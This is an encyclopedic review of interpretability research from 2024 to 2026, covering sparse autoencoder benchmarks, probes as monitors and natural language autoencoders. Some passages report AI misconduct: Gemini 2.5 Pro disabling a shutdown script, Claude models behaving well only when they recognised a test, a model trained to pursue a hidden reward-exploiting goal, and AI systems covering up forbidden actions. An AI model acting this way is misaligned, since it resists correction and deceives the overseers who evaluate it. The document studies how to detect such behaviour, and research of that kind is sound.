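The laboratories knew that the target was only a proxy. Templeton and colleagues chose settings using their training loss, which combines reconstruction error with the sparsity penalty, but had "little confidence that it is optimal". Lieberum and colleagues wrote that the field had no consensus on a reliable measure of quality, and reported the standard measures for their autoencoders. Gao and colleagues' real goal was to find features useful in applications such as steering a model or detecting anomalies. A reconstruction curve can't show whether a dictionary does these jobs better than a method that needs less compute.

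## 2024–2026: Sparse autoencoders are compared with simpler methods

By mid-2024, new sparse autoencoder designs were reconstructing activations increasingly well, but there was little evidence that their features were more useful than a linear probe or a well-worded prompt. Over the next two years, several groups compared them, and the simpler methods usually did better when people already knew which concept they wanted to detect or control. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had released Gemma Scope seven months earlier, cut back its research on autoencoders. In later papers, autoencoders closed much of the gap with simpler methods on one of the tests. Defenders argued that autoencoders are best used to find concepts nobody has thought to look for, and that the tests didn't measure this.

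### Feature absorption

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) described a fault caused by the sparsity penalty. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" as (1, 0) and everything else about the word "short" as (0, 1). The activation is (1, 0) for "sun" and (1, 1) for "short". The natural dictionary has one feature for each direction, and both are active on "short". But an autoencoder can lower its penalty by changing the second direction to (1, 1)/√2, which has length 1 and already includes "starts with S".

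| Dictionary | Coefficients for "sun" | Coefficients for "short" | Penalty for "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 2λ |
| Second direction includes the first | 1, 0 | 0, 1.41 | 1.41λ |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both words perfectly, so training favours the one with the smaller penalty. The encoder can compute that dictionary's coefficients in one step, as max(0, x₁ − x₂) for the first feature and √2 x₂ for the second. The first feature still looks like a detector for words that start with S, but it does not activate on "short". Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one.

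Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption by training a small autoencoder on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When a specific feature could occur only alongside a more general one, the general feature stopped responding whenever the specific one was present. The autoencoder still recovered the two unrelated features correctly. Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this situation, so training longer on the same objective does not fix it.

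The example of "short" comes from a real autoencoder in Gemma Scope. One feature responded to most words that start with S but not to "short", and a feature for "short" carried the missing information. That feature pointed only slightly in the "starts with S" direction, but it compensated by being about five times as active. Deleting the "short" feature harmed the model's ability to name the word's first letter far more than deleting any other feature. After the researchers removed its "starts with S" component, deleting it no longer had a significant effect.

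Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, and more of it in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports the same trend and a different failure, in which some very sparse autoencoders had no proper feature for a letter. The closest features responded to between 9 and 70 percent of that letter's words, and no other feature absorbed the rest.

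People usually check a feature by reading the texts that activate it, so they don't see the words it misses. A feature labelled "deception" could fail to activate on one kind of deception, because a narrower feature covers it, without safety researchers noticing. Linear probes are trained without the sparsity penalty that encourages these gaps. None of the autoencoders in the study recognised first letters as well as a probe did.

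### Steering 500 concepts

Steering means changing a model's activations while it writes, to push the text towards a chosen concept. Anthropic's early demonstrations had made this look like a natural use for autoencoders, but hadn't compared it with asking the model to write about the concept. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *AxBench*, on two Gemma 2 models, at two layers of each. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope features and had GPT-4o mini write examples containing each concept. They gave 144 examples per concept to the methods that need labelled data.

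To test steering, they gave the model ordinary instructions and had a language model give each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low rating reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a single zero makes the score zero. They used half of the instructions to choose each method's steering strength and the other half to score the method.

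They tested detection separately and scored it by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
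| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Difference in means, a very simple method, takes the average activation on texts with a concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as the concept's direction. It beat the autoencoder on both tests. A classifier that only counted words also detected concepts much better than the autoencoder, scoring 0.914.

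The autoencoder's detection score reflected the descriptions of its features more than the features themselves. When Wu and colleagues chose a feature for each concept using the labelled examples instead of Neuronpedia's descriptions, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The autoencoder usually had a good feature for the concept, but it wasn't the one chosen by description. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the automatic descriptions were partly to blame, since they tended to name particular words and miss broader ideas. Choosing features with labelled examples didn't improve steering, however, and the linear probe steered even worse than the autoencoder despite being one of the best detectors.

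Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) report in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that some features mainly respond to the model's input, others mainly affect its output, and few do both. One feature responded strongly to the word "primary", but amplifying it only made the model repeat "school". Another promoted words for hair and, when amplified, produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair, although the texts that activated it had no apparent connection to hair. Researchers who pick features by reading the texts that activate them will therefore often pick ones that steer poorly.

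Their remedy is a quick test. They turn a feature up while the model continues a neutral phrase, "In my experience," and check whether the words associated with that feature become likely. Keeping only the features that did well on this test raised the autoencoder's steering scores on the larger Gemma model:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
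| Autoencoder, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder, with the strictest selection | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but much of it appeared when they reran the original experiment without selecting features. They suggest that different instructions or an inconsistent judge may have caused that part. Compared with that rerun, selection improved the score by 86 percent at one layer and 21 percent at the other. The average also leaves out concepts whose features failed the test, while the figures for LoRA and prompting cover all the concepts. This matters because someone may need to steer towards one of the excluded concepts.

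In a second reply, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) took posts that users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange had tagged by topic, and matched each tag to the feature whose activity best predicted it. They kept only the best matches, up to 50 per forum. For several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting. The result shows that some features have a predictable effect on the output, but the method relies on labelled data, which autoencoders were supposed to make unnecessary. How to choose features is still unsettled. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features with the highest statistical scores for a concept are not the best set for steering towards it.

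Prompting is a hard baseline to beat because developers train chat models to follow prompts. It also reveals nothing about how a model works internally. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with features a kind of controlled damage. That makes it unattractive in a product but useful in research, where a successful intervention confirms what a feature does. The replies undermine AxBench's claim that autoencoders steer much worse than every serious alternative, but they give no practical reason to steer with a feature when a prompt would work.

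### Probes on 113 datasets

A month after AxBench, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes work better when they use sparse autoencoder features. They plausibly could, because an ordinary probe can use every number in an activation and may fit coincidences when there is little data. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should have fewer chances to make this mistake.

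The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether a sentence was grammatical. For each task, they found the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose average activity differed most between the two answers, and fitted a linear probe to those alone. For comparison, they trained five standard classifiers on the raw activations. To give autoencoders a fair chance, they also ran tests under four difficult conditions: very few examples, lopsided classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data.

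Researchers who try many autoencoders and report the best result on each test will find some wins by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose a method for each task before seeing the test data, as someone with a real task would have to. They picked the best method on separate validation data, once with autoencoder probes among the options and once without, and compared the two choices on the test data. With plenty of clean data, they chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including these probes slightly lowered the average score. Including them also gave no meaningful improvement when data was scarce or classes were imbalanced. For wrong labels and altered test data, where validation data would mislead, they compared one autoencoder probe directly with an ordinary probe, which did better on average.

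A feature described as "mentions of living rooms" identified English sentences containing the phrase "living room" almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The description made the feature seem more general than it was.

Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes on a single dataset. They had recorded each feature's highest activity anywhere in the text, while Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last word fragment. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried Anthropic's approach on 60 of the datasets, the share on which autoencoder probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. But the ordinary probes in that comparison still used only the last fragment. When they also tried ordinary probes that used the whole text,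 the autoencoder probes' share fell to 8.7 percent, which meant that more than half of the apparent wins had come from a weak baseline.

The features did help reveal faults in the data. In a dataset meant to separate human writing from ChatGPT's, one of the most useful features responded mainly to punctuation. The researchers found that the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human ones with a space. They then found the same fault without an autoencoder, by running an ordinary probe over millions of word fragments and reading what activated it most. The autoencoder had the advantages that it splits a pattern into parts a person can read separately, and that Neuronpedia already has descriptions of many of those parts. Those descriptions exist because so many people had invested in autoencoders.

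Kantamneni and colleagues didn't consider their paper a "wholesale critique" of autoencoders, and probing is only one possible use. The paper's senior author, Neel Nanda, and a co-author, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, had both worked on Gemma Scope, so some of the most damaging evidence came from people who had helped make autoencoders popular.

### Good scores from poor dictionaries

These comparisons raised the question of why years of better reconstruction hadn't produced more useful features. For *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs and scored them on eight measures. Besides reconstruction, the measures covered absorption, automated descriptions, and whether researchers could change or remove one concept without disturbing others.

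Reconstruction turned out to be an unreliable guide to performance on the other measures. The clearest example was the Matryoshka design, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones to learn general and specific features at the same time. It was slightly worse than several rivals at reconstruction, but at the usual levels of sparsity it came first on five of the eight measures, including absorption. A researcher who looked only at the standard curve would have rejected it. Most other designs got worse at separating concepts as their dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, even though their reconstructions improved.

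SAEBench gave developers better targets, but most of its measures compare autoencoders with each other. Karvonen and colleagues note that simpler methods outperform all the autoencoders on several of the tasks. The Matryoshka design's advantage at removing unwanted concepts disappeared on a smaller model, perhaps because that model represented the concepts poorly.

In January 2025 Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and found that automated scoring rated the features about as interpretable as those from trained models. This may be because many of the features respond to a single word fragment, as they did in Bricken and colleagues' shuffled network. Such features are easy to describe, so they can score well without revealing anything the model has learned.

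Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the measures in two more ways. First, they created artificial activations from 3,200 known features packed into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. As in language, some features were common and others very rare. They gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and sparsity, which nobody knows for a real model. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, which would normally count as respectable, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. The recovered features were mostly common ones.

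When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them and the other three recovered almost none. The low figures therefore don't apply to autoencoders in general. Real features also don't occur independently, unlike the ones in this experiment. But the experiment confirms that a dictionary can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the features that produced them, especially the rare ones.

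In the second test, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping part of each one random. In some, the dictionary's directions stayed exactly where they had started. In others, the random part was the encoder, which decides when each feature is active. A third kind could adjust its directions during training, but only within a limited angle of their random starting points. The paper's main comparisons are close:

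| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact but not related ones | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The 0.79 comes from the third kind, whose directions were only partly random. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which still allows a learned component of length 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The autoencoders with completely fixed directions are a cleaner control, and they did worse, explaining 58 percent of the variance and scoring 0.57 to 0.62 at changing facts. Training the directions therefore improved these results, but it made little difference to detection. At one level of sparsity, random and trained directions both scored 0.70, perhaps because some feature in a dictionary of more than 70,000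 will match almost any concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues present this as criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Adebayo and colleagues said much the same about saliency maps after a similar test in 2018.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment meant to help them decide whether to continue their own programme. They reasoned that if autoencoders were going to help with ambitious goals, such as detecting a deceptive model, they should already help with some ordinary task. Even if an autoencoder didn't beat a good baseline, coming close while working differently would have been encouraging.

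The task was to recognise when a user intends harm, which is useful for monitoring a chatbot. This is harder than spotting dangerous words, because some harmful requests in the data were disguised to get past a model's safeguards, and some harmless ones asked for something innocent to be done with alarming text. A disguised harmful request counted as harmful even if the model answered it.

The team trained probes on 4,046 examples and validated them on 1,014. It then tested them on another 3,850 examples, from different sources and with different disguises, to see whether they had learned to recognise harmful intent or only the peculiarities of the training data. The researchers expected autoencoders to do better on these examples because, as Kantamneni and colleagues had also reasoned, a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

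Instead, the ordinary linear probe generalized better. Trained on one layer of a Gemma 2 chat model, it scored an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. No single sparse autoencoder feature fitted the training examples well. A probe that combined about 20 features did well on both the training examples and new examples of the same kind, but was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones.

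One possible reason was that the team had trained the original autoencoders on general text, while the task involved chatbot conversations. Training them further on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the ordinary probe. Training new autoencoders on chat data alone worked about equally well, as did several other variations.

They also fitted ordinary probes to the autoencoders' reconstructions. If a reconstruction contains everything relevant, a probe fitted to it should match one fitted to the original activations, however awkwardly the dictionary divides the information up. The probes on reconstructions did worse by only about 0.002 on familiar data, but on unfamiliar data they did worse by 0.048 with the original autoencoders and 0.039 with those given chat training. The autoencoders had therefore discarded some of the information that helped a probe to generalise.

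The comparison was slightly unfair to autoencoders in one respect. While preparing the data, the researchers noticed that one of the best autoencoder features for separating harmful from harmless requests seemed to detect question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before the main experiment, so the ordinary probe benefited from data that an autoencoder had helped to clean. The researchers thought they might have found the problem without an autoencoder given more time, but they weren't sure.

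Smith and colleagues could not determine why the features fell short. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts inside the model, in which case even a perfect dictionary would struggle. Or the concepts may exist in the model but the dictionary may lack them or represent them badly, which better dictionary training could fix.

The team decided to give basic research on autoencoders lower priority, at least for now. It called the probing results "disheartening" but said they would not have justified the decision alone. It also cited AxBench, the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, and an earlier experiment in which autoencoders did worse than other methods at removing dangerous biological knowledge from a model. Absorption and other faults had accumulated, and the few successes against good baselines mostly involved narrow or artificial tasks. The team argued that if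 autoencoders were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat other methods. It suspected that the field had invested too much in them.

Smith and colleagues wrote that autoencoders "will remain a tool in our toolkit", and they were hopeful about using them to investigate puzzling behaviour in models. They welcomed further research into specific faults, citing the Matryoshka design as a good example, but wanted less effort to go into improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. The decision was also part of a wider change in the team's strategy.

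### The objection from Sam Marks

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who had built circuits from autoencoder features, objected that the team had misunderstood what its experiment tested. In his view, it tested the hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which might be false for reasons unrelated to autoencoders. Even if an autoencoder split activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, with nothing missing, he would not necessarily expect a probe on a few of those concepts to generalise better than an ordinary one.

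He is right that a sparse probe's failure doesn't show that a dictionary is wrong. "Harmful intent" could depend on hundreds of real concepts, and a probe restricted to 20 of them would then fail however accurate they were. But his objection doesn't cover the test on reconstructions, because that probe could use everything the autoencoder had kept, and a complete decomposition would not have lost information. In the same discussion, a member of the DeepMind team also argued on practical grounds that a large gap on a task people care about counts against autoencoders, whether the fault lies in the dictionary or in the idea that harmful intent is a single concept.

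Marks considered it a fairer test to let people use their understanding of the features. In an earlier experiment, he and his colleagues had studied a classifier that was meant to infer people's professions from their biographies but had also learned to rely on gender. They read descriptions of the features it used and deleted those related to gender. Unlike training an ordinary probe for gender, this didn't require biographies labelled by gender. Somebody later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well, and Marks agreed that this made the result less impressive. He still thought the approach could matter for problems without such a shortcut, like distinguishing a model that gives the answer it believes from one that gives the answer it expects people to believe.

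Participants agreed more about discovery, since autoencoders, unlike probes, don't need anyone to name a concept first. One participant compared autoencoders to clustering, which sorts data into groups that nobody has defined in advance and can suggest good hypotheses even if the groups are partly arbitrary. On this view, absorption is a problem but not a fatal one, because the researcher will check any promising hypothesis by other means. But the participant was unsure whether autoencoders suggest better hypotheses than simpler methods, including some that don't need access to a model's internals.

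### The search for a hidden goal

The best evidence for autoencoders as a discovery tool comes from an audit that Marks and other researchers, mainly at Anthropic, published in the same month as the DeepMind study. They trained a language model to pursue a goal it would not reveal, which was to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. They taught the model about a set of supposed errors, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of them. The model then also exploited errors from the list that its training had not specifically rewarded.

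Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data discovered the goal, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. The successful teams' methods included examining autoencoder features, trying to provoke revealing behaviour and searching the training data.

The audit is closer to the problem safety researchers face than any of the benchmarks are. Nobody gave the teams a concept to detect, so they couldn't have started by collecting labelled examples and fitting a probe. The audit shows that features can help researchers find a problem nobody has named for them, at least when the model's makers planted it.

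The audit is much weaker evidence of whether the teams needed an autoencoder, since they could combine it with other methods. Marks himself later listed the audit among the cases where a simpler method, semantic search, was a good baseline. Semantic search finds passages by meaning rather than exact wording and doesn't require looking inside the model. He concluded that training data was easier to understand without interpretability tools than he had realised.

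## 2025–2026: Laboratories change their research priorities

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority in March 2025. By December it had also given up its larger goal of reverse-engineering a whole network, and a year later Anthropic's team described a similar change. Both teams now wanted results that would help make current models safer. Simple methods such as probes and steering became more common, and Anthropic's researchers invented two methods for describing activations in words. Other researchers returned to studying single neurons. Much of the field had abandoned this approach because of evidence that one of the researchers who found it now believes he misread.

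### Google DeepMind's measurable tasks

On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues set out DeepMind's new strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They start from a goal they call a North Star, such as finding evidence that a model is secretly working against its developers. Since nobody can yet study the dangerous systems of the future, they then choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models. Success on a good proxy task would convince them that they had moved closer to the goal.

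Auditing a model with a planted goal meets that standard. Reducing an autoencoder's reconstruction error doesn't, because nobody could say how small the error had to be or what a smaller one would allow researchers to do. The team had spent much of 2024 on that problem and now thought it had made "significant tactical errors". It learned more from testing whether probes built on autoencoder features generalised better, which they mostly didn't. Nanda and colleagues still recommended autoencoders for finding things nobody had thought to look for, but advised building a dataset instead when researchers already knew what they wanted to study.

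Nanda, McDougall, Conmy and Rajamanoharan had all helped popularize the older methods, but they were now arguing against relying on them.

Their main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had unexpectedly shown no misaligned behaviour on the company's usual alignment tests. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it noticed one. While the model ran, Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction in activation space associated with awareness of being tested. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8 percent.

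The subtraction removed only part of the awareness, and the 8 percent rate comes from a model with altered activations, so it doesn't measure how often the ordinary model misbehaves in use. But ordinary steering was enough to show that the score of zero was misleading. Sparse autoencoders did no better on this problem, despite all the work on using them to find cleaner directions.

Nanda and colleagues advise starting with the methods that take the least effort: prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning. In one of their investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and would be shut down if it asked for the next one. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its reasoning and suspected that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they told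 it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied.

Although an interpretability team achieved this, it required no interpretability. It also depended on Gemini's written reasoning being informative, which is not guaranteed for later models.

The new strategy also discourages work on GPT-2 small. Nanda and colleagues consider tiny models, toy networks and models built to misbehave too different from current systems to be good places to explore. They don't rule out such projects, but want a more convincing case for each. They allow curiosity-driven research on more realistic models, with a time limit. In their own work, they aim to see some sign within two weeks that an idea is working, and then test it on a proxy task.

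### Anthropic's reasons for changing

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic. The team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and working out how the components interact. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

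One reason is that written reasoning may become less useful for catching problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The approach that explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown would therefore reveal less about a model that thinks more internally. Anthropic wants white-box monitors, which inspect activations directly.

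The other reason is that there are now real incidents to investigate. Lindsey mentions AI systems that attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what caused a model's decision, and the company has to explain the cause to the public. A complete description of the network might help eventually, but investigators need to explain a specific incident now.

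DeepMind's team had put more emphasis on what the old programme had failed to deliver, while Lindsey puts new demands first, but the two accounts are compatible. Anthropic also kept room for basic research on how models think and how training generalises, and Lindsey includes new ways of describing a model's thinking at different levels of detail. The team still aims to understand models, but making a complete list of their parts is no longer its main goal.

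### Probes as monitors

A linear probe can monitor a model's activations during use with little extra compute, because the model already computes the activations and the probe only calculates a weighted sum of them. Smith and colleagues' probe for harmful requests had already achieved an AUROC of 0.999 on unfamiliar data.

That score is less reassuring for a service with many users. AUROC measures only ranking, but anyone running a monitor has to choose a threshold and deal with false alarms. Suppose 100 out of a million conversations involve deception, and a monitor catches 95 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others. It raises 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Such a probe could still be useful as a first filter before a slower, more accurate check.

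Deception is harder to label than harmful requests. Researchers can tell a model to lie and record its activations, but a probe trained on these lies may not detect deception that occurs without instruction. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss subtler deception.

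At the end of 2025, researchers were still publishing more on reverse engineering than on deception detectors. *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, part of a review of that year's research, lists 33 papers on reverse engineering and 11 on detecting lies and deception. Those 11 include detectors that don't look inside the model, so the number of papers on probes may be lower.

### Turning activations into sentences

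A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. Investigators often don't know what to look for, which was the best argument for sparse autoencoders. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a different tool for this situation in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained a model to describe its own activations in English. Kantamneni had led the comparison of autoencoder probes with ordinary ones the year before.

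A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses two altered copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of the numbers that would normally represent a word, and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. If h is the original activation and ĥ the reproduction, training minimises

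‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary fitting. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, in which it writes several descriptions and becomes more likely to write the ones that lead to accurate reproductions. This training doesn't require labels of the model's true thoughts, which are unknown.

The formula doesn't require readable descriptions. When the researchers started from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer produced nonsense, so they first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. A penalty then discouraged the verbalizer from drifting too far from the style of those summaries.

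They measured success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the NLA's average error to the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The first round of training typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

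A practical discovery is better evidence than this score. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the only obvious cue was the word "vodka", but the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the user had mentioned it. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that the training data paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they found such pairs when they searched the data.

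The researchers also tested whether changing a description would change the model's behaviour. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the descriptions suggested that it planned to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though steering worked only about half the time and some lines were garbled.

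In another experiment, the model had to pick an odd number, but according to its instructions, even numbers earned a reward. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering with the difference produced more odd numbers than steering in a random direction. The edit contained no word the model was supposed to output, so this result is stronger evidence than the rhyme experiment that the description captured something the model used.

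### False details and good reconstructions

NLAs often invent details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Broad themes were more often right than names or supposed quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby words were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the descriptions became more informative on other tests, so more training of this kind doesn't seem to fix the problem.

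Researchers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they can't check claims about the model's thoughts this way. Anthropic told general readers that it considers an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction of the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that an accurate reconstruction shows only that the explanation contains enough information to identify the activation. The explanation could still be wrong about what the activation does.

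For example, suppose the verbalizer used a passage about Paris to describe every plan to rhyme with "rabbit", and the reconstructor learned to turn passages about Paris back into that plan. The reconstruction would be perfect even though the description was false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so a code based on particular words is unlikely. But these tests wouldn't detect the Paris code, because the translated passage would still be about Paris.

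Such an extreme code is unlikely, because the verbalizer started from honest summaries, and deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But that difference was too noisy to verify individual claims. Šekrst and Geld are right that the reconstruction score can't establish faithfulness, so the evidence for NLAs is only as strong as the separate checks.

The hardest case is one that matters a lot for safety: whether a model believes it is being tested but doesn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random words from each response by Opus 4.6 and counted the transcript as "aware" if the description of any one of them referred to a test. They applied this to 16 evaluations and to ordinary use:

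- In Anthropic's own Claude Code sessions, the measure flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.
- On 10 of the 16 evaluations, it flagged more than 5 percent. In 7 of those 10, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.
- Steering the model towards awareness raised the measure, and steering away from it lowered it.
- Making the prompts more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations tested.

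Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the exact percentages mean little. If each description had a 0.1 percent chance of mentioning a test by mistake, checking 50 descriptions per transcript would wrongly flag about 5 percent of transcripts. On a test that tempted the model to commit blackmail, the NLA detected less awareness than the model had stated openly in writing. The measure is more useful for comparing conditions than for estimating how often a model suspects a test.

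Šekrst and Geld offer another explanation for the pattern, which is that the model may represent a prompt as artificial, or recognise the format of a benchmark, without believing that anyone is testing it. Either would respond in the same way to all of these changes. The distinction matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether the model is behaving well only because it thinks it is being watched, though it may not matter much to an engineer trying to make tests realistic.

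### The hidden goal again

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the model that Marks and others had trained to exploit errors in reward models. This time the auditor was an AI agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and given different sets of tools. To succeed, the agent had to find that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models, not just list the habits.

With an NLA, the agent could succeed without seeing any of the model's training data. It would ask the model for a recipe, notice the unnecessary chocolate and read descriptions that connected the chocolate to known errors in reward models. A sparse autoencoder trained on similarly general data didn't reliably help, whichever other tools the agent had. Its features picked up individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that linked them.

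This is the clearest published advantage of NLAs over sparse autoencoders, but the setup made success more likely in two ways. The researchers chose a layer where earlier work had found features for errors in reward models. Output from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned the individual habits but not reward models, and auditors of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to credit evidence from inside the model, because they thought the old rules undervalued it.

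Agents that could search only the text from the model's first stage of training found the incriminating documents almost immediately, and adding an NLA to this simpler method gave them no further advantage. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they mostly looked in the later stages, but an NLA did help them. An NLA therefore seems most useful when investigators lack the relevant data or don't know where to look.

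Running an NLA also requires two language models, each about as complicated as the one under study. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes a training method meant to reduce false claims. It reports that a 4-billion-parameter model could describe a larger model's activations better than verbalizers based on the larger model. If that result holds more widely, describing activations could take less compute, though a small model's fluent descriptions would need the same independent checks.

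### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's second method, the Jacobian lens, produces a list of words instead of a paragraph. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced it in July 2026. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the lens estimates how strongly an activation inclines the model to produce that word, now or later in the text.

An older method, the logit lens, skips the remaining layers and applies the model's final scoring step straight to an activation. This often fails in earlier layers, which may arrange information differently from the last one. The Jacobian lens corrects for this by measuring how a small change in layer ℓ at position t affects the final layer at the same position or a later one, t′:

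J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Each derivative is a grid of numbers called a Jacobian. Averaging the Jacobians over many positions in 1,000 prompts removes effects that depend on one particular context. To read an activation h, a researcher multiplies it by this average, J, and then applies the model's usual final steps to get a ranked list of words.

Suppose an activation h is (1, 2), and the final step scores "Paris" by the first number and "Rome" by the second. The logit lens ranks Rome first. But if later layers generally swap the two numbers, J is the matrix that swaps them, so J × h is (2, 1) and the Jacobian lens correctly ranks Paris first.

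When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five while introspecting, the lens listed "halfway" and "done" as the count progressed, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. The lens also listed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit errors in reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code.

These lists might contain words that are merely associated with the text, so the researchers also intervened on the model's activations. The lens gives each word a direction in activation space, so they could swap one concept for another and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. When they suppressed all of these directions, the model still wrote fluently but did poorly on more complex reasoning. They concluded that the directions form something like the "global workspace" described by one theory of the brain, a limited store of information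 that many processes share. They took no position on whether a model has experiences.

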